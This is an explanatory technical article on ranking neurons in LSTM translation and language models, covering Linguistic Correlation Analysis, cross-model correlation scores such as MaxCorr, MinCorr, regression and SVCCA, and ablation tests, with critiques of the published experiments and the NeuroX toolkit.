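# Ranking neurons in language and translation models by correlation, and testing the rankings by ablation

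## What is a neuron in a language model, and what makes one salient?

Neuron ranking is a technique in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A network that translates or predicts text turns each word into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each position in that list is a neuron, and a ranking sorts the neurons by how much they matter. Two papers from overlapping teams at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this technique to language. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which uses labelled words to find the neurons that carry a given property. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for neurons that reappear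 in separately trained networks. Dalvi's team also used a version of that method. Both teams tested their rankings by switching neurons off and measuring how much performance fell.

### From words to activations

When a network processes the sentence "The committee adopted the report", it computes five vectors of the same length, one per word. A neuron is one position in these vectors, say the 1,902nd, and its activation for a given word is the number at that position in the word's vector. The activation depends on context, so the two occurrences of "the" can get different values. Over a text of ten thousand words, a neuron has ten thousand activations, and the ranking methods work on these lists of numbers.

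The designers choose the length of the vector but do not assign meanings to its entries. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and any meaning an entry acquires is a by-product. Sometimes that meaning is easy to identify. In one English–French model, Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron with a strongly positive activation on "Supports" and a strongly negative one on "misappropriated", consistent with the difference between present and past tense. Of the ten words that most activated another neuron, nine were names of months and the other was "presidential".

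Both teams worked with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network takes in words in order and computes each word's vector partly from the vector of the word before. An LSTM also keeps a separate memory vector. In the notation of Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, the update at word *t* is

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

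Here *c* is the memory, *h* is the hidden vector, whose entries are the neurons being ranked, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. At every word, the network computes *f*, *i*, *o* and *g* from the new input and the previous hidden vector. The first three are gates with values between 0 and 1. The gate *f* sets how much of the old memory is kept, *i* sets how much of the new content *g* is added, and *o* sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden vector. Since tanh gives values between −1 and 1, every activation lies in that range, and both its sign and its size can carry information.

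The translation systems in these experiments have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the translation one word at a time. Early systems of this kind encoded the whole source sentence as a single vector. With attention, the decoder instead computes a weight for every source word before each output word and takes the weighted average of their vectors. Dalvi and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM encoder that processes the sentence in both directions, with 500-dimensional states. They describe 50 neurons as 2.5% of the total, which implies 2,000 neurons per word, consistent with two layers times two directions times 500. Bau and colleagues ranked only the 500 neurons of the encoder's top layer, so for them 50 neurons are 10%, a difference that matters when comparing the two papers' ablation results.

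The language model of Dalvi and colleagues is simpler. It is an LSTM that reads text only from left to right and predicts the next word, without producing a second sentence. It uses the hidden vector at the current word to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

Both teams left transformers, the architecture of current large language models, to future work. Recurrent networks must process a text step by step, which makes parallel computation difficult, a drawback noted in lecture slides from CMU (2025). In a transformer, each position instead uses attention to draw on all previous tokens (words or pieces of words), as Singh (2024) explains in *Natural Language Processing*. Some transformers, such as Google's BERT of 2018, also draw on later tokens. After the attention step, a feed-forward layer expands each position's vector into a larger set of units and shrinks it again.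 "Neuron" can therefore refer to several parts of a transformer, and a claim about neurons means little unless the reader knows which part it concerns. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use the word for any single output dimension of any component, which in the base version of BERT gives 768 neurons for a layer's output and 64 for each attention head. Other researchers use it only for the units inside the feed-forward layer, where one line of work covered in their survey looks for stored facts.

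### The measuring tools

The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. For the activations *x* and *y* of two neurons on the same words it is

$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{E[(x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})]}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

where the bars mark averages and σ the standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in an English–Arabic model that tends to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. Its closest match in an English–French model correlated with it at −0.69, which means that the second neuron largely follows the same pattern with the signs reversed.

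A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of a word from the model's activations. Given the vector for "held", a probe for tense should output "past". The model stays fixed while the probe trains, so the probe's accuracy shows what one can extract from the vectors, but not whether the model relies on any of it.

Ablation means removing a neuron's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what changes. Bau and colleagues, for example, ran the whole encoder as usual, set the chosen neurons to zero at every source word, and only then ran the decoder. (Whether zero is the right replacement value is a matter of dispute.)

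For translation, the damage appears as a drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a system's output matches reference translations. BLEU combines the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score of output that is too short. Suppose the system writes "the committee adopted the report" where the reference has "the committee approved the report". Four of the five words and two of the four pairs match, but none of the triples do. Plain BLEU would be zero on that sentence alone, although the translation is fine, so researchers compute it over a whole test set.

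Perplexity is the corresponding measure for language models, and lower values are better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next words. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were picking at random from 20 words each time.

### Salient for what?

A neuron that ranks high is called salient, but "salient" can mean two things. It can mean that the neuron carries information about a named property, such as verb tense. Linguistic Correlation Analysis looks for neurons that are salient in this sense, and it needs labelled words to find them. "Salient" can also mean that the model does worse at its own task without the neuron. Cross-model correlation aims to find these neurons and needs no labels, but its top-ranked neuron may be one whose role nobody can describe.

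An English verb has a tense whatever the network does with the sentence, but some tasks use tense more than others. Bau and colleagues looked for counterparts of their tense neuron across models with different target languages. The best match had an absolute correlation of 0.69 among the French models, but only 0.33 among models trained to copy English into English. They concluded that tense emerges in a real translation model but not in one that merely learns to copy. They also thought the matches were somewhat weaker in the Chinese models, possibly because Chinese does not mark tense explicitly. The Chinese result is weaker evidence than the gap between translating and copying, because the best Chinese match was 0.51, while Russian, which does mark tense, reached 0.50.

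A probe for tense could succeed even on a model that makes little use of tense, and ablating the neurons it found might then barely reduce the model's performance. Ranking neurons by their relevance to a property therefore measures something different from ranking them by their importance to the task, and a test of one ranking does not necessarily test the other.

### Brackets, length and sentiment

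Researchers found individual neurons with recognizable roles in language models some years before anyone ranked neurons systematically. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict text character by character, on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code, and coloured the text by the value of a single memory cell. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with each character until the next newline, so it tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code was indented further.

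The quotation cell kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back over at most 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They inferred the cells' roles from visualisations, though, which show when a cell is active but not how the predictions would change without it. Bau and colleagues recount that other groups found neurons that track length in both language models and translation systems in 2016.

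In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, again only to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte). They then fitted a classifier to its activations and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

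Radford and colleagues took this small gap as a sign that a single number holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment. They may be right, but the figures would look much the same if other units held the same information. A second experiment makes this case stronger than the earlier ones because it gives evidence about what the model uses, which no probe could have provided. They held the unit at a positive or a negative value while the model generated text, and the reviews came out correspondingly positive or negative, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

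### Do single units matter at all?

While these findings came in, a dispute arose in computer vision over whether such neurons deserve the interest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit in three image classifiers a class selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

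The first term is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and the second is its average activation on all other classes. A unit that responds only to images of one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to everything scores 0. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall loss on test images grew.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage from ablating a unit. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, an effect that came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through them might mislead. They acknowledged that they had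 measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as a texture. In a language model, a comparable feature would be a verb tense.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured the loss of accuracy in each class. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

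The worst of 365 results may look bad by chance alone. As a control, Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found less damage to the worst-hit class. They also confirmed the original finding that selectivity does not predict overall damage, but showed that it does predict damage to the worst-hit class. The two papers' measurements are therefore largely consistent, and the disagreement is about which measurement should decide whether a unit is important. Zhou and colleagues have the better case, because an average over hundreds of classes barely changes when the damage is confined to a few of them.

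Later work qualified the earlier findings without overturning them. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues (2019) found that some units matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none, and that several units can represent the same feature. Removing one unit at a time can therefore hide its role, because the others may compensate. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suspected that the field's conflicting results came from this reliance on single-unit ablation. They cite an experiment using cumulative ablation, which removes several units together, that suggested selectivity helps after all.

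The teams working on language knew of this dispute, and Dalvi and colleagues took the method of clamping neurons to zero from Morcos's paper. They then removed neurons in growing groups, which partly addresses the worry about redundancy. But BLEU and perplexity, like overall accuracy, are averages over a whole test set. If a neuron matters only for the names of months, removing it could ruin the few sentences that contain one and still barely change the score.

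## How does Linguistic Correlation Analysis rank neurons for a property?

Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) ranks neurons using text labeled for a property, such as text in which every month name is marked. It trains a probe to predict the labels from a model's activations, then ranks the neurons by the probe's weights. The ranking can be for one label, such as "noun", or for a whole set of labels, such as all the parts of speech.

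### Training the probe

Dalvi and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 sentences from the source side of their translation data and tested them on 4,000 sentences from the official test sets. Most of the labels came from standard taggers, programs that assign a part of speech to each word, so the probes learn to reproduce the taggers' output, including its mistakes. The semantic labels, which separate locations from decades, for example, came from an existing collection of 54,000 annotated English sentences.

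They ran the translation encoder over each sentence and stored the 2,000 activations of every word together with its label. They did the same with the language model. The probe itself is a logistic regression. For each label *l* it has a list of weights θ*ₗ*, one per neuron. To score a label for word *i*, it multiplies each activation in the vector **z***ᵢ* by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

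$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Dalvi and colleagues chose a linear probe because its weights are easy to interpret. If a neuron has a large positive or negative weight for "noun", a change in its activation has a large effect on the noun score. Earlier studies had also found that non-linear probes show similar trends to linear ones.

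Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct labels. The other two terms penalize the weights and together are called the elastic net. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

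The L1 penalty increases by the same amount for every unit of weight, however small the weight already is. If a neuron doesn't improve the fit enough to offset this penalty, its weight goes to zero or close to it, which leaves a short list of neurons with sizeable weights. The L2 penalty is almost zero for small weights, so it shrinks large weights and rarely removes small ones.

The L1 and L2 penalties also differ in how they treat neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and their weights in the probe must add up to 2. The weights could be 2 and 0, or 1 and 1. The L1 penalty is 2 either way. The L2 penalty is 4 for the first split and 2 for the second, so L2 favours sharing the weight, and both neurons appear in the ranking. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected to find single neurons devoted to one property as well as groups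 that represent a property jointly.

To choose λ₁ and λ₂, they tried nine values of each on English part-of-speech tagging. The probe's accuracy was 94.01% without any penalty and 93.40% with both set to 1e-5, the setting they then used for all languages and tasks. Almost all of the small loss came from the L1 term. Accuracy was 93.41% with λ₁ alone at 1e-5 and 94.01% with λ₂ alone at 1e-5. Raising λ₁ further reduced accuracy to about 91% at 1e-4, 83% at 1e-3 and 48% at 1e-2.

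However, the grid measures only accuracy, and two settings with nearly the same accuracy can rank the neurons differently. The L2 term was included to change how correlated neurons share weight. It may have done so even though it has no visible effect on accuracy at the chosen value.

### From weights to a ranking

For a single label, LCA sorts the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. It ignores the sign because a neuron that is reliably negative on nouns is as useful to the probe as one that is reliably positive.

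A ranking for a whole set of labels requires merging many such lists. The algorithm uses each label's weight mass, which is the sum of the absolute weights for that label, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a small percentage *p*.
2. For each label, take the neurons with the largest weights until they make up *p* percent of that label's mass.
3. Pool these neurons across the labels and append any new ones to the ranking.
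4. Raise *p* and repeat until it reaches 100.

Here is an example with four neurons, two labels and invented weights. The mass is 5.0 for nouns and 4.0 for verbs.

| Neuron | Noun weight | Share of noun mass | Verb weight | Share of verb mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 60% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 10% | 2.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 20% | −1.2 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.2 | 5% |

Suppose *p* rises in steps of 20 percentage points, and a neuron enters once the running total that includes it is no more than *p*. At 60%, neuron 1 enters through the noun list and neuron 2 through the verb list. Neuron 3 enters at 80%, because neurons 1 and 3 together make up 80% of the noun mass. Neuron 4 enters at 100%. The merged ranking is therefore 1 and 2 tied for first, then 3, then 4. Neuron 2 ranks high despite being nearly useless for nouns, because a neuron needs a high place on only one list.

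Dalvi and colleagues do not say what happens to a neuron whose weight crosses the limit. Their released code, part of the NeuroX toolkit (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018), includes that neuron. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 therefore enter at the first step, and the final order stays the same.

The rule in the code adds the top neuron for every label at the start, which matters in a real network. Suppose one neuron held 60% of the mass for "month" while hundreds of neurons shared the mass for "noun". Under the stricter rule of the worked example, the month neuron would not enter the ranking until *p* reached 60, after many minor noun neurons.

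According to the NeuroX documentation, the order of neurons that enter at the same step is arbitrary. In its example, neurons 2, 52 and 134 enter at 1% and four more enter at 2%. By default *p* rises in steps of 1%, so 2,000 neurons enter at an average of 20 per step, and a difference of a few places in the ranking means little.

The merging procedure also treats every label equally. A rare tag adds its top neurons to the ranking at the same rate as "noun", although nouns make up far more of the text. Accuracy over all words, the usual measure of success, depends mostly on the common tags, so the resulting ranking may not be the best one for that measure.

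### Testing the ranking on the probe

Dalvi and colleagues first checked the ranking by removing neurons from the probe's input. They kept the top 10% of neurons in the merged ranking, set all other activations to zero in the test data, and measured the accuracy of the probe they had already trained. They then repeated the test, keeping only the bottom 10%. The majority baseline in the table uses no network. It gives each known word its most frequent tag and each unknown word the most frequent tag overall.

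| Labels | Majority baseline | Translation: all neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Language model: all neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| English semantic | 84.2 | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 |
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 92.4 | 41.6 | 23.8 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 90.1 | 36.3 | 13.9 |
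| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 86.5 | 24.2 | 10.7 |

The top neurons beat the bottom ones in every row. For English parts of speech on the translation model, accuracy falls from 93.5% to 69.8% with only the top tenth of neurons and to 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. With the top 20%, it is 84.1%. The gap is much smaller for morphology, whose finer labels distinguish, for example, singular from plural future verbs. In German, the top tenth of the translation neurons gives 21.8% and the bottom tenth 15.7%.

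This test does not justify Dalvi and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking is correct for the task, because the probe being tested is the same one whose weights produced the ranking. Its score for a label is a sum of weights times activations. Keeping only the smallest weights leaves a sum close to zero for every label, so the probe has almost no basis for choosing between labels. The results fit this explanation. In the tuning grid, the lowest accuracy was 14.30%, presumably because the strongest penalties flattened all the weights and the probe gave every word the same tag. Accuracy with the bottom tenth of the English translation neurons is only slightly higher, at 15.8%. In French, the bottom tenth gives exactly 23.8% on two different models, as one would expect if both probes had defaulted to the same tag.

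A low score for the bottom neurons was therefore likely from the start. The results for the top neurons are more informative because they show how much the probe depends on its largest weights. A random tenth would have been a better comparison than the bottom tenth. The summary function in NeuroX prints a score for a random tenth, but the published tables omit it. The drop also overstates how much information the masked neurons held, because the probe learned its weights with all the neurons present. A probe retrained on the top tenth alone does much better.

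### Does the probe beat a word list?

Dalvi and colleagues checked the accuracy of their probes before ranking neurons, to make sure the weights were meaningful. The majority baseline is hard to beat because most words nearly always have the same tag. It reaches 91.6% on English parts of speech, and the translation probe adds only 1.9 points. The margins are wider for German parts of speech (4.3 points) and English semantic labels (5.9 points).

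Ten of the twelve probes beat the baseline. The exceptions are French parts of speech with the language model, where the probe has 92.4% and the baseline 92.8%, and French morphology with the translation model, where the probe has 88.0% and the baseline 89.5%. The paper states that the first is the only exception, although the second shortfall is larger. By the team's own criterion, the ranking for French morphology in the translation model has a weak basis, but a poor probe does not prove that the activations lack the information.

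Even when a probe beats the baseline, most of its accuracy may come from recognising individual words. If the activations identify the current word as "the", the probe can learn that "the" is a determiner without the model representing determiners as a class. The neurons with the largest weights might then be ones that identify frequent words. Hewitt and Liang's control task checks for this by giving every word a random label. If the probe also learns the random labels, it can memorise words, so its accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence that the model represents the property. The 2018 experiments had no such control, but Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, built one into the toolkit.

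### Neurons for months, negation and numbers

Dalvi and colleagues list the ten most activating words for the month neuron (number 1,925 in their English–French model) and for two others. The list for neuron 1,960 contains "no" (with and without a capital), "not", "nothing", "nor", "neither" and "none", along with "or", "whether" and "appeal". For neuron 1,590, all ten words are two-digit numbers, from 10 to 61.

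The labels can also describe properties other than grammar. The team trained another probe to predict whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. The top neuron for this task, number 1,903, is strongly negative at the beginning, rises through zero in the middle and is strongly positive at the end.

These lists make the rankings easier to believe, since a neuron with ten numbers on its list clearly has something to do with numbers. But a list of ten words covers only the extreme end of a neuron's range, and it may fit more than one description. The 2023 paper gives similar lists for transformers, and it labels one neuron in XLNet, a language model of BERT's generation, as a neuron for verbs in the third person singular. Its top words are "achieves", "drops", "installments", "steps", "lapses" and "refunds". "Installments" is not a verb, and four of the others can be plural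 nouns. The neuron might respond to the final "s" instead of the verb form, and a probe for verbs would give it a large weight either way.

### What a weight can mean

LCA uses the size of a weight as a measure of a neuron's importance for a label. The size may not match the importance for several reasons, all of which the four-neuron example shows.

One is the scale of a neuron's activations. Suppose neuron 1 had activations ten times as large, with everything else the same. The probe could make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight, so the noun weight would drop from 3.0 to 0.3 and the verb weight from 0.2 to 0.02. Neuron 1 would then have the smallest weight for both labels and would fall from joint first place to last, even though it carries the same information.

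The L1 penalty is ten times as large for a weight of 3.0 as for a weight of 0.3, and the L2 penalty is a hundred times as large. A neuron with a narrow range needs a large weight to have any influence, but the penalties may keep its weight small. A narrow range can therefore move a neuron up or down the ranking, depending on how strong the penalties are.

In the LSTMs of the original experiments, every activation lies between −1 and 1. This limits the differences in scale between neurons, but one neuron may still vary across the whole range while another stays within a tenth of it. The differences can be much larger in transformers. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (Sajjad, Alam and colleagues, 2021) compared the variance of activations across the layers of four transformers and found marked differences, particularly in the first and last layers. The variance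 in GPT-2's middle layers was so high that the researchers had to cut off the axis of their graph. A ranking that pools neurons from all layers therefore compares weights that are effectively in different units.

The standard remedy is the z-score, which subtracts a neuron's average activation μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

After normalisation, every neuron has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a weight measures the effect of a typical change in the neuron. In a preliminary experiment, Sajjad and colleagues ranked normalised neurons for parts of speech and found that BERT's last layer also contributed substantially to the top neurons. They recommend normalising first in any work that interprets activations. A claim such as "layer 3 holds most of the grammar" may partly reflect the size of the activations in layer 3.

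Normalising does not stop correlated neurons from splitting the weight between them. If the network contained an exact copy of neuron 1, the L2 penalty would favour a noun weight of about 1.5 on each. With ten copies, each would have about 0.3, less than the 0.5 on neurons 2 and 4. The copies would then be at the bottom of the noun list, even though they are the best evidence for nouns. NeuroX can partly solve this by grouping neurons whose activations correlate and keeping one from each group, but it picks that neuron at random, so either of two near-identical neurons could appear in the ranking.

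A neuron can even rank high for a property it carries no information about. In a hypothetical example, neuron A's activation is the sum of a signal for tense and a signal for position in the sentence, while neuron B carries only the position signal. The probe can isolate tense by subtracting B from A, with weights of 1 and −1. B then ties with A for first place in the ranking for tense, although B alone reveals nothing about tense. The translation model does have neurons that follow position.

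The probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' weights. Adding 2 to neuron 4's weight for every label would raise all the scores equally and leave every prediction unchanged. But its noun weight would become 2.5, moving it from joint last to second on the noun list. The penalties prevent this by favouring small weights. Without them, the weights that LCA sorts would have no unique best values.

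### Running the method in NeuroX

Most people who use LCA today probably do so through NeuroX, so its defaults matter. The first version was a visual tool in which a user could rank neurons, colour a text by their activations, and switch them off to see how the translation changed. It supported only one translation library and one ranking method, according to Dalvi and colleagues in 2023, although its makers had described it as suitable for any neural model. The redesigned version is a Python library that works with all the transformer models in the Hugging Face collection and includes several ranking methods besides LCA.

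Transformers often split a word into pieces, but linguistic labels apply to whole words. NeuroX therefore gives each neuron one activation value per word, and the user chooses whether to take it from the first piece, the last piece or the average of all the pieces. If there is no labelled text, the user can define a property by a word list or a rule, such as "ends in -ing". A probe trained on that rule finds neurons for a spelling pattern, which may not be neurons for a verb form.

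NeuroX does not normalise activations before training the probe. Its loader joins the activations from all layers into one long vector per word, and another function copies these vectors unchanged into the training matrix. Anyone who follows the advice of Sajjad and colleagues has to compute the z-scores separately. Multiplying each weight by the neuron's standard deviation after training would correct for scale in the final ranking, but not for the uneven effect of the penalties during training.

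The penalties in NeuroX also differ from those in the published formula. The code takes the square root of the L2 term, so the same value of λ₂ gives a different penalty strength. According to a note in the code, this makes no difference because λ₂ scales the term anyway, which is true if the user retunes λ₂. The code also averages the prediction error over small batches of words, while the formula sums it over all words, and this further changes the balance between error and penalty. A value of 1e-5 copied from the paper's formula into another program could therefore give a noticeably different ranking. Both penalties are zero by default in NeuroX, so the default settings give logistic regression without the elastic net.

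## How can neurons be ranked without labels, by comparing separately trained models?

Cross-model correlation uses additional models instead of the labels that Linguistic Correlation Analysis requires. A researcher trains the same kind of network more than once, varying the starting weights, the training text or both, and looks for neurons whose activations rise and fall together across the networks. Bau et al. and Dalvi et al. both hypothesized that neurons with counterparts in the other networks matter most to the task.

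Separate training runs share a task but differ in the chance details of training, so a neuron that appears in every run, such as one for brackets, is probably useful for the task. But the runs also share an architecture and use text in the same language, so a neuron might reappear because it computes an easy feature of the text, whether or not the model depends on it. Matching neurons across runs can't distinguish between these explanations, so both teams followed up with ablation.

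### Matching units in image classifiers

The idea came from computer vision. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers wanted to know whether the classifiers had also learned the same features.

Shuffling the units of a layer, together with their weights, does not change what the network does, so a unit's number cannot identify its counterpart in another network. Li's team therefore matched units by behaviour. They ran two networks on the same images, correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of the other, and paired it with its best match. They chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. The probe weights in Linguistic Correlation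 Analysis do depend on that scale.

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, while the best match for others had a correlation of only about 0.3. The share of units with no match above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

A unit without a match may still carry information that the other network has. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five units on average was enough to predict a unit in the other network fairly well, and in the second layer two or three were enough. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the same small groups of features but divide them among units differently. One network might use six units for human faces where another uses five, leaving one unit without a match. They left for future work the question of how removing a network's rare, poorly matched units would affect its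 performance. The two language teams ran essentially that test on LSTMs.

### Four scores

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models, three for each of five target languages and three that copy English into English. Within each group of three, each model was trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. All 18 take English input, so the team could run them on the same test sentences and compare their neurons word by word. Below, $x_i^m$ stands for the activations of neuron *i* in model *m* over all words in the test set, and ρ is the Pearson correlation.

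**MaxCorr** is the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in any other model:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

**MinCorr** takes the neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these:

$$\mathrm{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m} \; \max_{j} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

**Regression** predicts the neuron from all the neurons of another model together. Its score is the mean squared error of the best linear prediction over the *T* words of the test set, and the neuron with the lowest error ranks first:

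$$\mathrm{LinReg}(x_i^m) = \min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( x_i^m(t) - w \cdot x^{m'}(t) - b \right)^2$$

Unlike a correlation, this error depends on scale. A neuron that hardly varies has a small error even when the prediction is poor, unless one first rescales all neurons to the same variance.

**SVCCA**, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, compares two whole models. It first reduces each model's vectors to the directions that account for 99% of their variance, where a direction is a weighted mix of neurons. It then finds the direction *a* in one model and the direction *b* in the other whose values correlate most strongly:

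$$\rho_k = \max_{a_k,\, b_k} \; \rho\left(a_k \cdot x^m,\; b_k \cdot x^{m'}\right)$$

SVCCA repeats this step, each time requiring the new directions to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and ranks the directions by ρ*ₖ*. Because it ranks directions rather than individual neurons, it can't be used to choose a single neuron to switch off.

The scores differ in how they expect a model to store information:

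| Score | In the ranked model | In the comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | One neuron | One neuron, in at least one model |
| MinCorr | One neuron | One neuron, in every model |
| Regression | One neuron | Any number of neurons |
| SVCCA | Any number of neurons | Any number of neurons |

For example, suppose one model has a neuron for position and another for quotation marks, with activations *p* and *q* that are uncorrelated and vary equally. A second model holds the same two signals, but its neurons carry (*p* + *q*)/√2 and (*p* − *q*)/√2. The position neuron's best match in the second model has a correlation of only 0.71, although both models have the same information. Regression recovers *p* exactly by adding the second model's neurons and dividing by √2, and SVCCA finds a direction in each model such that the two have a correlation of 1.

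### A worked example with three models

The choice between MaxCorr and MinCorr can reverse a ranking. The table gives invented figures for three neurons in model 1.

| Neuron | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.90 | −0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

MaxCorr ranks A above B because A has an almost exact counterpart in model 2, while MinCorr ranks B above A because model 3 has nothing like A. Which order is better depends on why A is missing from model 3. If A reflects a quirk that models 1 and 2 happen to share, MinCorr's order is better. But if model 3 spreads the same information over several neurons, A may be just as important as B. Adding a fourth model can't lower a neuron's MaxCorr or raise its MinCorr, so scores from experiments with different numbers of models are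 not comparable.

Neuron C shows why the absolute value matters. Dalvi and colleagues use a version of MaxCorr with three models for each language pair, but their printed formula takes the maximum of ρ, not of its absolute value. Suppose C's highest positive correlation with any neuron is 0.15. The printed formula then gives C a score of 0.15 and ranks it last, although both other models contain a neuron with a strong negative correlation to C.

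We should expect mirror images in an LSTM because the sign of a neuron is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of the weights that compute a neuron's new content *g* also reverses the sign of its memory and activation at every word. If all the weights applied to that activation are reversed too, the network's output doesn't change. Training is therefore equally likely to produce either version. For the tense neuron in the English–Arabic model, all nine of the closest matches in the French, Russian and Chinese models had the opposite sign. The two teams share members, and the missing absolute value may be only a misprint. But if the code followed the formula, the published ranking placed some widely shared neurons too low.

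### What the top neurons encode

Bau and colleagues listed the ten highest-ranked neurons of an English–Spanish model under each score. For each neuron, they measured how much of its variance disappears once one knows the word's position in the sentence:

$$1 - \frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid \text{position})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

They did the same for token identity (which word it is). Neuron 464 is the clearest case of a position neuron. Position explains 92% of its variance and token identity only 10%. The neuron ranks first under both MaxCorr and regression, and second under MinCorr. For neuron 260, token identity explains 94% of the variance and position under 1%.

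The team concluded that MaxCorr and especially MinCorr tend to find position, while regression and especially SVCCA tend to find token identity. Counting the neurons for which one of the two explains more than half the variance gives a more mixed picture for MaxCorr:

| Ranking | Position | Token identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
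| SVCCA (directions) | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The token percentages are slightly too high, since a word that occurs only once in the test set explains its own activation perfectly. The error is probably small, because the token explains only 6.1% for one neuron on the MaxCorr list.

Bau's team attribute the difference between the rankings to how the models store position and word identity. Position is simple enough for an encoder to represent in a few neurons. A word carries several kinds of linguistic information, so its identity tends to be spread over many neurons, where only regression and SVCCA can match it. MinCorr also favours position because a neuron scores well only if every other model has a counterpart, and a count of words is likely to be useful whatever the target language.

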